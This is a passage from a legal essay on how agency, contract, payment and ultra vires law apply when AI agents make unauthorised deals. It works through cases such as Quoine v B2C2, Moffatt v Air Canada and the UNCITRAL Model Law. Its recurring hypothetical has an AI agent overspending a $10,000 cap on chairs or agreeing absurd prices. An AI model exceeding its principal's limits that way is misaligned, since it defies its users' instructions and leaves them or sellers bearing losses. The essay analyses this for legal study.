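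Maria's claim falls in between. Section 35a rules out full automation, but if officials normally decide such claims from written documents, the arguments for human decision support a less strict rule. Under that rule, an authority could let the agent decide if a statute clearly covered that kind of software, tests showed it did at least as well as caseworkers, and a named official could explain and correct its decisions. A flat ban is still easier to enforce, because a court can apply it without examining the software.

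## When an unauthorised deal binds the principal

An AI agent can exceed its instructions even when its user was legally allowed to delegate the task. If it does so while buying something, the user will want to get out of the deal, but the seller, who may have known nothing about the instructions, will want to be paid.

Suppose a company lets its AI agent spend up to $10,000 on office chairs, and the agent orders $14,000 worth. The seller receives the order through the company's account, cannot see the cap and ships the chairs. The company refuses to pay. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so applying the older rules means arguing that they extend to it.

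The agent had no actual authority for the order. A reasonable person told to spend up to $10,000 would not think the company wanted to spend $14,000, and buying the extra chairs was not incidental to anything the company asked for. The seller therefore needs another way to hold the company to the deal.

### What the seller had reason to believe

Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see a principal's private instructions. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, an actor can bind a principal if the outsider reasonably believes that the actor has authority and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. If a company appoints a purchasing manager but privately limits her orders to $10,000, a $14,000 order she places with a supplier who does not know about the limit normally binds the company.

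Whether the company is bound to buy the chairs depends on what it led the seller to believe. If the company opened a trade account, registered the AI agent as a buyer and paid without complaint for 130 desks that the agent ordered last spring, the seller has a strong case. The seller's case is much weaker if the agent found the shop on its own and said it was buying for the company, because an agent cannot create apparent authority through its own claims.

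Many orders will fall in between. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, points out that a merchant may see only a request from an agent that some platform recognises. The login, the payment token and the platform's badge can all be genuine without showing that the company approved this seller or this price. A court might treat the badge as the company's own conduct if the company chose the platform and knew how it would present the agent, but nobody has tested this.

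If the company did nothing to present the agent as its buyer, the seller may still have a claim in estoppel. Under section 2.05, a person is liable to an outsider who justifiably changed position in the belief that a deal was on that person's account. The person must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and not taken reasonable steps to correct it. If a company employee reads the seller's order confirmation and ignores it, and the seller then covers the chairs in a fabric that nobody else will want, the seller has a good claim. Estoppel would not help if the chairs were still in their boxes and easy to resell. Apparent authority doesn't require the seller to have changed position.

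Now suppose the order carries a signed credential, like those South and colleagues propose, stating the $10,000 limit. The seller can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $14,000, so neither doctrine binds the principal. A seller whose software checks credentials automatically has little basis for objecting that no employee read this one. Two orders for 70 chairs each, placed an hour apart, would be a harder case, because each is within the limit. Whether the seller should have added them up depends on whether the credential limits each order or the total.

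### Whether a tool needs authority

Apparent authority depends on outsiders seeing the AI agent as separate from the company, and Mik doubts that they do. A customer using a shopping bot on Amazon's website would probably think they were dealing with Amazon, and would not form any belief about the bot's authority. The doctrine fits even less well if the software runs in the background or deals only with another AI agent. Mik also objects more broadly that a tool needs no apparent authority, which would mean that the company itself ordered 140 chairs.

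Mik reports that DeMott thinks apparent authority could still supply "anchor points for liability" when someone holds the tool out to others. The chair order gives her some support, because an agent that introduces itself as the company's buyer and presents a credential with its own spending limit looks like a separate buyer.

The two views usually lead to the same result. When the shop can see the cap, for instance, the tool view also protects the company, because an order with a $10,000 limit attached is not a clear offer to pay $14,000. The views differ when the agent finds a shop by itself. The company has given that shop no indication that the agent has authority, so under agency law the order does not bind the company. On the tool view, the company's own software placed the order, so the company probably has to pay. Mik's account is simpler and fits the Restatement's treatment of software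 better, but it puts more of the risk on users.

### Statutes on electronic agents

American legislation mostly treats software agents as tools. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 2 calls software that acts without human review an "electronic agent", and the official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it. But the drafters foresaw that AI might one day let such programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly.

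Section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so the company can't escape the contract just because no employee meant to buy 140 chairs. Massachusetts uses the same words in its version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*).

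Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes an act of the person's electronic agent. The comments give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stock levels fall within set parameters. The chair order went outside its parameters, so the example doesn't settle whether it is attributable to the company. Even if it is, its effect depends on the circumstances and other law. The seller could therefore prove that the order was the company's and still have to argue that it was binding.

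Under Section 10 of the Act, someone who mistypes an order on a website can cancel it if the site gave them no chance to catch the mistake, provided they promptly tell the seller, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have not benefited from them. This rule protects individuals who make mistakes when dealing with another person's software, so it doesn't help a company whose own software overspent. The company might be able to avoid the order if the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error and only the seller failed to follow it. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

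The comments also describe a buyer whose own system changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000. In the chair case, the company set a budget and let the agent choose the number, so there was no original order to change. The two cases would be very similar if the company had asked for exactly 100 chairs and the agent had ordered 140.

American contract law rarely lets a party escape a contract because of its own mistake. It may do so if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, but not if the mistaken party bore the risk. If a company's AI agent mistakenly orders 140 chairs at the normal price, the seller has no reason to suspect an error, so the company will probably have to pay.

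### An absurd price and a seller that is also software

Suppose instead that the agent agrees to pay $25,000 for each chair, 250 times the normal price. A human seller who read that order would know something had gone wrong. The seller couldn't reasonably believe that the company had authorised it, and the company could avoid the contract for mistake. But if the seller also uses an AI agent, perhaps no person read the order.

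Apparent authority is hard to apply when the seller's system accepts an order automatically, because the doctrine requires an outsider who believes the agent has authority. The seller might rely on a belief it formed earlier, when it set its system to accept orders from registered accounts. But that general belief would hardly extend to chairs at $25,000. The law of mistake raises a similar problem because a court must decide whose knowledge counts.

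Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software then began closing out the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at whatever price was available. When B2C2's program could not calculate a market price, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, while the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin.

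Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void because of the customers' mistake. Four of the five judges disagreed, reasoning that the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and had no knowledge of their own. The judges therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. B2C2 won because he had not set the fallback price to exploit a trader's mistake, or knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it.

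Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error.

The majority's test works fairly well for a program whose author chose the price, but badly for an AI agent that a seller has told to "sell chairs for at least $90". The model's developer knows nothing about the chairs, and the seller was thinking about offers that were too low. If a court looks only for someone who foresaw a mistaken offer of $25,000, it will usually find nobody, and the seller will keep the windfall. Mance's test avoids this because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the trade. The majority's emphasis on deterministic programs leaves a later court some room to treat AI agents differently.

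### An international model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for legislators and has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Unlike the American act, it expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner".

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed. If they have agreed none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. In the guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three factors point to the company that wanted the chairs, even if a provider ran the software. Attribution does not settle liability, though, and the article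 is not meant to displace agency law.

Article 8 gives the company a possible way out. The seller may not rely on an action if two conditions are met:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

The company easily meets both conditions if the agent pays $25,000 for a chair. In the original order, it fails the second because the seller could not see the cap. If the seller can see the cap, the first condition is the harder one to meet. A company that has read about AI agents exceeding their instructions might reasonably have expected its own agent to overspend, and the more often agents do so, the harder it will be for a company to call it unexpected.

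The second condition is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's in *Quoine*, because it covers what the seller ought to have known. The drafters considered a separate rule for determining the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but dropped it and left judges to identify the relevant factors. Article 8 is optional because some of those involved thought that existing law could handle surprises and that a special rule might interfere with it.

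No state appears to have enacted the Model Law, though the evidence is not conclusive. A September overview from UNCITRAL (2026) lists enactments of its other model laws but has no column for this one. Mauritius's *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* replaces the definition of "electronic agent" with one of "automated message system", the term used in a 2005 UN convention. The 2024 Model Law uses "automated system".

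More countries may follow. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate text intended to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws. Businesses need not wait, because the parties can override both articles by agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft terms that build on the Model Law in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

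### Promises made by chatbots

The best-known ruling on an unauthorised promise by software is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), and it does not use agency law. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot said customers could claim a discount within 90 days of buying a full-fare ticket. Air Canada did not offer the discount retroactively and refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

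The tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. Because the chatbot was part of the website, the airline itself had given the wrong information, and the tribunal did not need to decide what authority the chatbot had.

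The choice of doctrine affects what a customer can recover. Apparent authority could have made the promise itself binding, however carefully Air Canada had tested the chatbot. Under negligence, a company might owe nothing if it took reasonable care, or if the customer would have bought the same ticket anyway. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads the case as suggesting that companies cannot disclaim responsibility for the acts of AI tools they deploy. The decision's reasoning does not support so broad a reading, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

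A Chinese case reported in January 2026 had the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and, when challenged, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the user's claim. It held that an AI system cannot make a promise in its own right, that the company had not agreed to be bound by the chatbot's output, and that the user had no reasonable basis for relying on it. The last point resembles the test for apparent authority and helps explain the different results. Airlines do offer bereavement fares, but few people would expect a technology company to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about the location of a campus.

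No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an AI agent's unauthorised purchase binds its user. In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon objected to the access, but the users wanted the purchases. Frankfurt Kurnit also discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against a vendor of screening software on the theory that it was the employers' agent. That case does not concern contracts. It also does not establish that software can be a legal agent, because Workday is a company and can be one itself.

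### Getting the money back

If the company paid for the chairs by card, it may dispute the charge before anyone argues about contract law. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an AI agent that is told to reorder the usual printer toner but buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. Card fraud systems look for stolen credentials and hijacked accounts, and have no clear way to handle a complaint that the customer's own agent exceeded its instructions. The merchant can show a valid login, a confirmed payment and a delivered product, but none of these shows that the agent followed its instructions.

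United States federal law generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, or if the cardholder benefited. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 to it for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because letting him have the card had given him apparent authority. A company that stores its card with an AI agent is in a similar position.

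Regulation E, the rule for electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, refers only to actual authority, which appears more generous to consumers, but it makes an exception for anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login. Under the official commentary, a consumer who does this is fully liable for any transfers that exceed the person's authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Both rules also concern payments by a "person" other than the customer, so if an AI agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment and neither rule protects them.

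The test in European Union law is instead whether the payer consented to the payment in the form agreed with the payment provider. A user who set a $10,000 cap with the provider could argue that they never consented to a payment of $14,000. Someone who only typed the cap into a chat with the agent would find this harder to argue, because the provider never agreed to that form of consent.

A refund from the card issuer would not cancel the order for the chairs. The seller could still sue for the price. If the company had already started using all 140 chairs, it might have accepted the order despite the cap.

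## Accepting or rejecting an unauthorised act afterwards

Under agency law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, which makes the act binding as if the principal had authorised it from the start. Suppose a company's AI agent has a budget of $10,000 and buys 140 chairs at $100 each from a shop it found by itself, so that apparent authority does not already bind the company. If the company wants the chairs anyway, it can ratify the order.

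No court appears to have applied ratification to a purchase by an AI agent. The rules are easier to follow if a human purchasing manager placed the order.

### What ratification requires

The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement, which defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Under section 4.01, a company can affirm the act by saying so or by behaving in a way that others can reasonably take as consent. Sections 4.02 to 4.08 cover the conditions for ratification and its effects.

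The company can accept the manager's unauthorised purchase afterwards only if she acted, or claimed to act, as its agent. If she was buying for a rival firm, the company cannot take over the contract.

A company can ratify an unauthorised order only if it existed when the agent placed the order and has legal capacity when it ratifies. In an English case from 1866, promoters bought wine for a hotel company they had not yet registered. The company later tried to ratify the purchase and then went into liquidation, and the court made the promoters pay. A founder who uses an AI agent to furnish an office before registering the company likewise risks having to pay personally.

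To ratify an act, a company must know the material facts. A director who approves "the chair order" believing it is for 100 chairs has not ratified an order for 140. DeMott, in *Ratification*, adds that the approval must identify the act. In *Siener v. Zeff*, which she describes, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state bar fund, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by doing so. A Colorado appeals court held that this was not clearly a ratification, because he had signed nothing stating that taking the fund's money would have that effect. By the same reasoning, a company that accepts a goodwill credit from its AI provider has not necessarily ratified the chair order.

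Ratification takes effect from the date of the original order. DeMott compares the principal's position to holding an option. If the price of the chairs rises to $130, the company can ratify, and if it falls to $70, the company can refuse and buy elsewhere. American law limits this advantage by letting the seller withdraw at any time before ratification. It also bars ratification after a change in circumstances that would make it unfair to bind the seller. English law gives the seller no right to withdraw, because a later ratification takes effect from a date before the withdrawal. In Germany the seller can demand an answer, and if none comes within two weeks, the law treats the company as having refused.

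Finally, the company must accept the whole transaction. It cannot keep 100 chairs and reject 40, even though its budget allowed exactly 100. It can propose this, but if the seller agrees, they have made a new contract. Dutch law is less strict and may require a seller to accept part of a deal to limit its losses. Under Indian law, as Patel (2026) explains in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, the outcome depends on whether the authorised part can be separated from the rest, so the company might be left with 100 chairs even without ratification.

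A company that ratifies the order also becomes responsible for whatever the manager said to get the deal. If she got a discount by falsely telling the seller that the company was about to open three more offices, the company faces the legal consequences of that statement.

### Agents who do not say whom they act for

In *Keighley, Maxsted v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant named Roberts had authority to buy wheat up to a certain price for himself and the firm Keighley, Maxsted jointly. He could not get it at that price, so he bought it from Durant for more. He meant the wheat for the joint account but did not mention the firm, so Durant thought Roberts was buying for himself. The firm approved the purchase the next day, but when Durant tried to deliver the wheat, neither Roberts nor the firm would take it. Durant then found out about the arrangement and sued the firm.

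The House of Lords ruled for the firm. Chest of Books' *Story Case* explains that a person cannot ratify a contract that someone else made without authority and without telling the other side he was acting as an agent. *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* quotes Lord Shand, who contrasted an agency that could be proved with "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor".

Unlike the English rule, the current Restatement lets an undisclosed principal ratify. DeMott, who drafted it, points out that the English rule also hurts outsiders, since a seller like Durant cannot hold the undisclosed principal to a contract that the principal approved afterwards.

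This difference could matter for AI agents that buy through their provider's account, where the seller sees only the provider's name. If the provider is the user's legal agent and the software overspends on chairs, an American user could adopt the purchase, but an English user could not, and the provider would be left with the chairs. The provider's records might show that the user had asked for chairs an hour before the order, which would answer Shand's worry about proof. The English result would still be the same, because the seller contracted only with the provider.

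### Using the chairs, staying silent or objecting

If the company learns about the 140 chairs and lets its staff use them, it has ratified the order and owes $14,000. It has probably ratified the whole order even if it unpacks only 100 chairs.

A company that objects to an unauthorised purchase still ratifies it if it then treats the goods as its own. LawNet's *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (2016) reproduces a case from Ceylon in which a buyer repudiated a purchase that his agent had made without authority. The seller insisted on the contract. The agent then took delivery of part of the goods and shipped it to the buyer, who dealt with it and accounted to the seller at the contract price. The court held that the buyer had ratified the contract.

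According to DeMott, a principal who knows all the facts but says nothing has not consented by silence alone. Past dealings can change this. If a company has always complained about wrong deliveries within a day or two, the seller may reasonably take three weeks of silence as acceptance. South African courts protect the principal more and find ratification only if there is no other reasonable interpretation of the principal's conduct.

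A principal who stays silent may also be bound by estoppel, which section 4.08 of the Restatement extends to people who appear to have ratified an act. In *Worboys v Carter and another*, reported in Estates Gazette, a land agent had agreed to transfer a farm tenancy that the tenant never really wanted to give up. The tenant did not make this clear, and the man expecting to take over sold his own farm. A deputy High Court judge ruled against the tenant. If the company said nothing while the seller turned away another customer for the chairs, the seller could make a similar argument.

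If the company objects as soon as it finds out about the unauthorised act, it has not ratified it, and the remaining question is how to undo the delivery.

### Whether software can act on someone's behalf

The first condition is hard to meet if an AI agent replaces the manager. The Restatement allows ratification of an act by someone who acted or purported to act as an agent, and a program cannot be an agent. The American Law Institute's page describes a case in which a marketing company sent an unlawful text message. The Ninth Circuit held that the defendants could not ratify the message because the company was neither their agent nor claiming to be. Read literally, the same rule would stop anyone from ratifying what software does.

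A court could avoid that result by extending the doctrine to consider what the seller saw. An order marked "placed on behalf of" the company looks the same whether a manager or a program wrote it, and the condition exists partly so that the seller knows whom it is dealing with.

On the tool view, the order was the company's own from the start, so the company does not need to ratify it. The company also cannot wait to see what happens to chair prices before deciding whether to be bound, and it cannot escape by objecting promptly. This is simpler for sellers but harsh on a user whose agent ignored a clear limit, especially if the seller has lost nothing but the sale.

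Ratification would still have some use. DeMott notes that it can settle doubts about authority even when nobody is likely to challenge the deal, for instance when a lender wants to know whether a contract is enforceable. A company unsure which view a court would take could remove the doubt by ratifying an order it wants to keep.

### Unread logs and "approve all"

AI agents usually record what they do, so a company may have a complete but unread record of an out-of-scope act. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. An unread log entry does not give the company that knowledge. Venable's definition of ratification also requires knowledge of the material facts. The warning in its *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that acts "left unchallenged" may bind a company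 through ratification is therefore too broad for acts nobody knew about.

But ignorance does not always protect the company. Under the Restatement's commentary, a court may find that a principal accepted the risk of not knowing if it ratified without investigating, despite having facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A card alert for $14,000 on a $10,000 budget is such a fact. If a manager dismisses the alert and has the chairs unpacked, she will struggle to rely on not having read the log.

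Payment is normally good evidence of ratification, but many companies have software that pays invoices automatically. Chest of Books' *Sec 985 What Amounts To Ratification* gives an old example in which a corporation's agent, without authority, promised an employee house rent as well as wages. The corporation did not ratify that promise by paying the wages, because it did not know about the rent. An automatic payment that no employee noticed is even weaker evidence of ratification. The same reasoning should apply if a second AI agent reviews the first one's purchases and marks them "accepted", unless the company authorised the second agent to accept purchases over the budget.

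Ratification is harder to apply to small purchases. Suppose an AI agent buys 6,000 stock photographs at 50 cents each over a year, although the company told it to use free ones. The finance team sees $250 a month on the card statement and asks no questions. Saying that the team ratified each purchase would be artificial, since it did not know what the agent had bought. If a manager learns about the purchases and lets them continue, her silence mainly affects later ones. Under the Restatement, a principal's acquiescence in earlier acts helps show what an agent may reasonably think it is allowed to do, so the next purchase may be within the agent's actual authority.

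Suppose the agent sends the manager a weekly list of 300 purchases with a button marked "approve all", and she clicks it without reading. Section 4.06 protects only people who were unaware that they lacked the facts, and she knew that she had not looked. Her click therefore probably ratifies whatever the list showed plainly, including a line for 140 chairs at $14,000, even if she did not know about the chairs. It should not cover a three-year maintenance contract listed only as "office furniture". A jury following the Ninth Circuit's instruction might be more lenient with her, because that instruction requires full knowledge and a conscious decision.

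The design of the list therefore affects how well a click shows consent. Tang (2026), in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, advises providers that a checkbox is not enough to prove a user authorised a purchase, and that the record should show what the user reviewed and when. Listing over-budget purchases first would give better evidence of consent than sorting by date.

### Sending the chairs back

A company that wants to reject an unauthorised order should tell the seller promptly and clearly, before the seller spends more on it. It should also stop the AI agent from dealing with the seller, because the agent might otherwise confirm a delivery slot after the company has rejected the order.

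If there was no contract, each side must return what it received, which lawyers call restitution. The company gives back the chairs and the seller refunds any payment. If the company used 20 of the chairs before anyone knew about the mistake, it has not ratified the order, but it may owe their reasonable value, which could be less than the contract price. If the same chairs sell elsewhere for $80 each, the company might owe $1,600.

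AI agents often buy things that cannot be returned, such as advertising that people have already seen or computing time that a program has already used. The supplier would have to show that the company benefited and by how much. A company that never wanted the advertisements could reply that they were worth nothing to it.

A company cannot choose whether to accept or reject the act if it is already bound by apparent authority or under the tool view. If it writes to reject the chairs, it breaches the contract. The payment may also be hard to recover. Tang notes that under American rules for wire transfers and business payment orders, an unauthorised payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Consumers who pay by credit card can dispute goods they did not accept, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

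Accepting an unauthorised purchase may affect a company's claim against whoever overspent. In the United States, ratification normally releases the agent from the principal's claims, but not if the principal ratified to avoid a loss. A company that keeps 140 unauthorised chairs because return shipping would cost $5,000 could rely on that exception in a claim against a human manager. If its complaint is against an AI provider, it should say in writing that keeping the chairs does not waive the claim.

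### When there is no agent to sue

If the company rejects the chairs and the seller resells them for $85 each, the seller has lost $2,100. If a human manager had ordered them, the seller could recover that money from her. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who claims to contract for someone else impliedly warrants that they have the power to do so. If they lack that power, they owe the outsider compensation, including the benefit the outsider expected from the deal. The manager is liable even though she honestly misread her budget. She avoids liability only if the company ratifies the contract, if she told the seller that she gave no such warranty, or if the seller knew that she lacked authority.

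English law has a similar rule. In the *Marlbray* case, a husband contracted to buy property for himself and his wife, who had neither authorised nor ratified the contract. According to i-law, he was clearly liable for damages for breach of warranty of authority.

An AI agent has no money and cannot give a warranty, so there is no "independent legal actor to absorb or share liability", as Venable puts it. If the company can reject the order, the seller bears the $2,100. If the company cannot, it pays for 40 chairs it did not want and has no manager to recover the excess from. The provider bears the loss only if a contract or some other rule requires it to. Tang considers the dispute between users and providers unresolved and expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

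### Who should bear the loss

One proposal is to treat the provider as the user's legal agent, which would put it in the manager's place. Section 6.10 would then apply to the provider, and the seller could claim the $2,100 from it. Providers often cap their liability in their terms of service, as *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, but a cap agreed with the user would not ordinarily bind the seller. A provider could still protect itself by having its software notify every seller that the provider gives no warranty of authority.

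In 2025, the European Law Institute, which drafts model legislation, adopted model rules on consumers' use of "digital assistants". The rules cover suppliers' liability to third parties. At the launch, the law professor Sophia Tang suggested that some of the liability provisions might be too burdensome for suppliers and discourage innovation (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission also thought that parts of the rules might go too far.

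The objection is weaker for a narrow warranty. A provider can promise that its agent will not exceed a cap entered in its settings, because ordinary software can enforce a numerical limit. It can't sensibly promise that the agent will choose well whenever the user's instructions don't cover something. Ximeng Tang's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* gives the example of an agent that books a flight within all the user's criteria but leaves only one hour between planes to clear customs and recheck bags.

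Businesses can also give each other warranties directly, so that the warranty comes from a company that can pay. Under the draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, each side warrants that it has set up its system to match the contract. One option requires a party that uses a kind of system the parties didn't agree on to compensate the other for its losses. This works for regular trading partners and members of a platform, but not for a shop the agent has only just found.

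Another approach gives the user a short time to object. The draft terms offer four ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome", which the parties can define as an action outside the user's own settings:

- The action does not bind the user, who need not give notice.
- The user must object promptly, and the two sides then review the action and may agree that it does not bind.
- The user must give prompt notice to reject the action, and may instead give prompt notice to accept it.
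- The action binds the user unless they reject it promptly.

The first option is risky for a seller who cannot see those settings, since a buyer who regrets an order could call it unexpected. The third leaves open what happens if the user stays silent. The last gives the seller a definite answer but reverses the usual approach to ratification, because a company that never opens its agent's log would be bound by orders it knew nothing about. That may be acceptable between businesses if the notice reaches a person and the seller does not ship until the deadline has passed.

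The European Law Institute's rules require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Some American commentators see a right to reverse transactions in existing law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) both point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on mistyped orders. That rule might help a user who typed $1,000 instead of $100 into a provider's shopping agent that offered no chance to correct the error, but it fits poorly when the agent received the right figure and ignored it.

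Insurance could cover the losses that remain when a user rejects an order or cannot undo a sale. Speakers at the European launch discussed it, but the published summary gives no details of a scheme. A seller could insure against rejected orders, or a provider could buy cover for all its users and include the cost in its fee. The provider is probably the better buyer, because it can see how often its agents overspend and can change the software. An insurer would need to know whether the agent broke its instructions or the user regretted the purchase, so it would probably require a record of the instructions that predates the order.

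## When an act beyond legal power is set aside

The company in the chair dispute had the legal power to buy 140 chairs. Its AI agent lacked permission to order them, but the company could have given that permission beforehand, and it could ratify the order afterwards. Neither step works if the principal itself has no legal power to do the act, as with the Fulham laundry that an English court stopped in 1921.

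An AI agent can follow its instructions exactly and still act ultra vires, or beyond its principal's legal power. It can also disobey them while staying within that power. An ultra vires act is traditionally void, so it never had legal effect and the principal has nothing to accept or reject. A voidable act has effect until someone entitled to set it aside does so.

### Companies

The classic company case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875). The company's founding document allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and to act as mechanical engineers and "general contractors". Its directors agreed to finance a railway in Belgium, which Riche was to build. Riche sued when the company later backed out. The House of Lords read "general contractors" as limited to engineering work of the kind the document described, so the company had no power to make the contract and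 it was void. Even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid.

The rule protected investors in a carriage maker who did not want to own part of a Belgian railway. It was hard on contractors like Riche, because courts expected them to have read the company's founding document. Companies soon began listing every business they could think of there, and legislatures eventually removed most of the rule.

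Section 124 of Delaware's General Corporation Law now provides that a company's act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. A shareholder may still ask a court to stop the act, the company may sue the responsible directors or officers for its losses, and the state's attorney general may sue to stop the business or dissolve the company. If a shareholder challenges a contract, the court may set it aside if that would be fair and everyone who signed it is a party to the case. The other side can then recover its losses, but not the profit it expected.

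In the UK, section 39 of the Companies Act 2006 prevents anyone from challenging a company's act on the ground that something in its constitution left it without capacity. If an outsider deals with the company in good faith, section 40 treats the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any limit in the constitution. The law presumes good faith, and knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers does not by itself show bad faith. If the other party is one of the company's own directors, section 41 makes the deal voidable, so the company can usually cancel it.

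The use of AI agents seldom raises questions about company powers today, partly because of these statutes and partly because most companies can now carry on any lawful business. Section 40 would not settle the chair dispute, however, because the $10,000 cap was an instruction to the agent, not a limit on the directors in the company's constitution. The seller would still have to rely on agency law or on the view that the software is only a tool.

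Charities are an exception. Suppose a charitable company in England lets an AI agent invest its reserves, and the agent buys something the charity's constitution forbids. Under section 42, the seller keeps the usual protection only if it did not know it was dealing with a charity, or if it gave full value without knowing that the purchase was beyond the charity's constitution or its directors' powers.

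### Public bodies

Outsiders get much less protection when they deal with public bodies, because limits on public power exist to protect taxpayers and voters, who have no say when an official signs a contract. In the 1980s the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham made hundreds of interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments on an imaginary loan. The House of Lords held in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991) that councils had no power to make these contracts, so they were void even though the banks had acted in good faith. Banks that had paid out more than they received had to sue to get the difference back.

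Parliament has since given English councils much broader powers. But if a council told an AI agent to find cheaper borrowing, the agent could still agree to a deal that no council has the power to make. The lender could not make that deal valid by proving that the agent had appeared to be authorised.

American law is equally strict when officials give people wrong information. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers told a government insurer's local agents that they were reseeding most of their wheat fields. The agents assured them that the crop was insurable, although the insurer's published regulations excluded reseeded wheat. After a drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that its agents have exceeded their authority. In *Office of Personnel Management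 v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability payments after following out-of-date official advice about how much he could earn.

Neither case involved software, but they suggest that someone misled by a government chatbot in the United States could do much worse than Moffatt did against Air Canada, at least if the chatbot promised a payment that the statute did not allow.

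### The cancelled humanities grants

*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* is the clearest recent case in which AI played a part in an ultra vires act. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) ruled on May 7 for scholars and associations who had challenged the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and public education in subjects such as history, had never cancelled so many grants at once.

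Congress gave the power to make these grants to NEH's chair, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The chair must normally wait for a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens before deciding on an application. The rules that apply after an award also refer to the chair and concern whether a particular recipient has done what the grant was for.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed four years of grants and rated each one's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12 they first met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body the president had set up within his own office. Both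 men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration.

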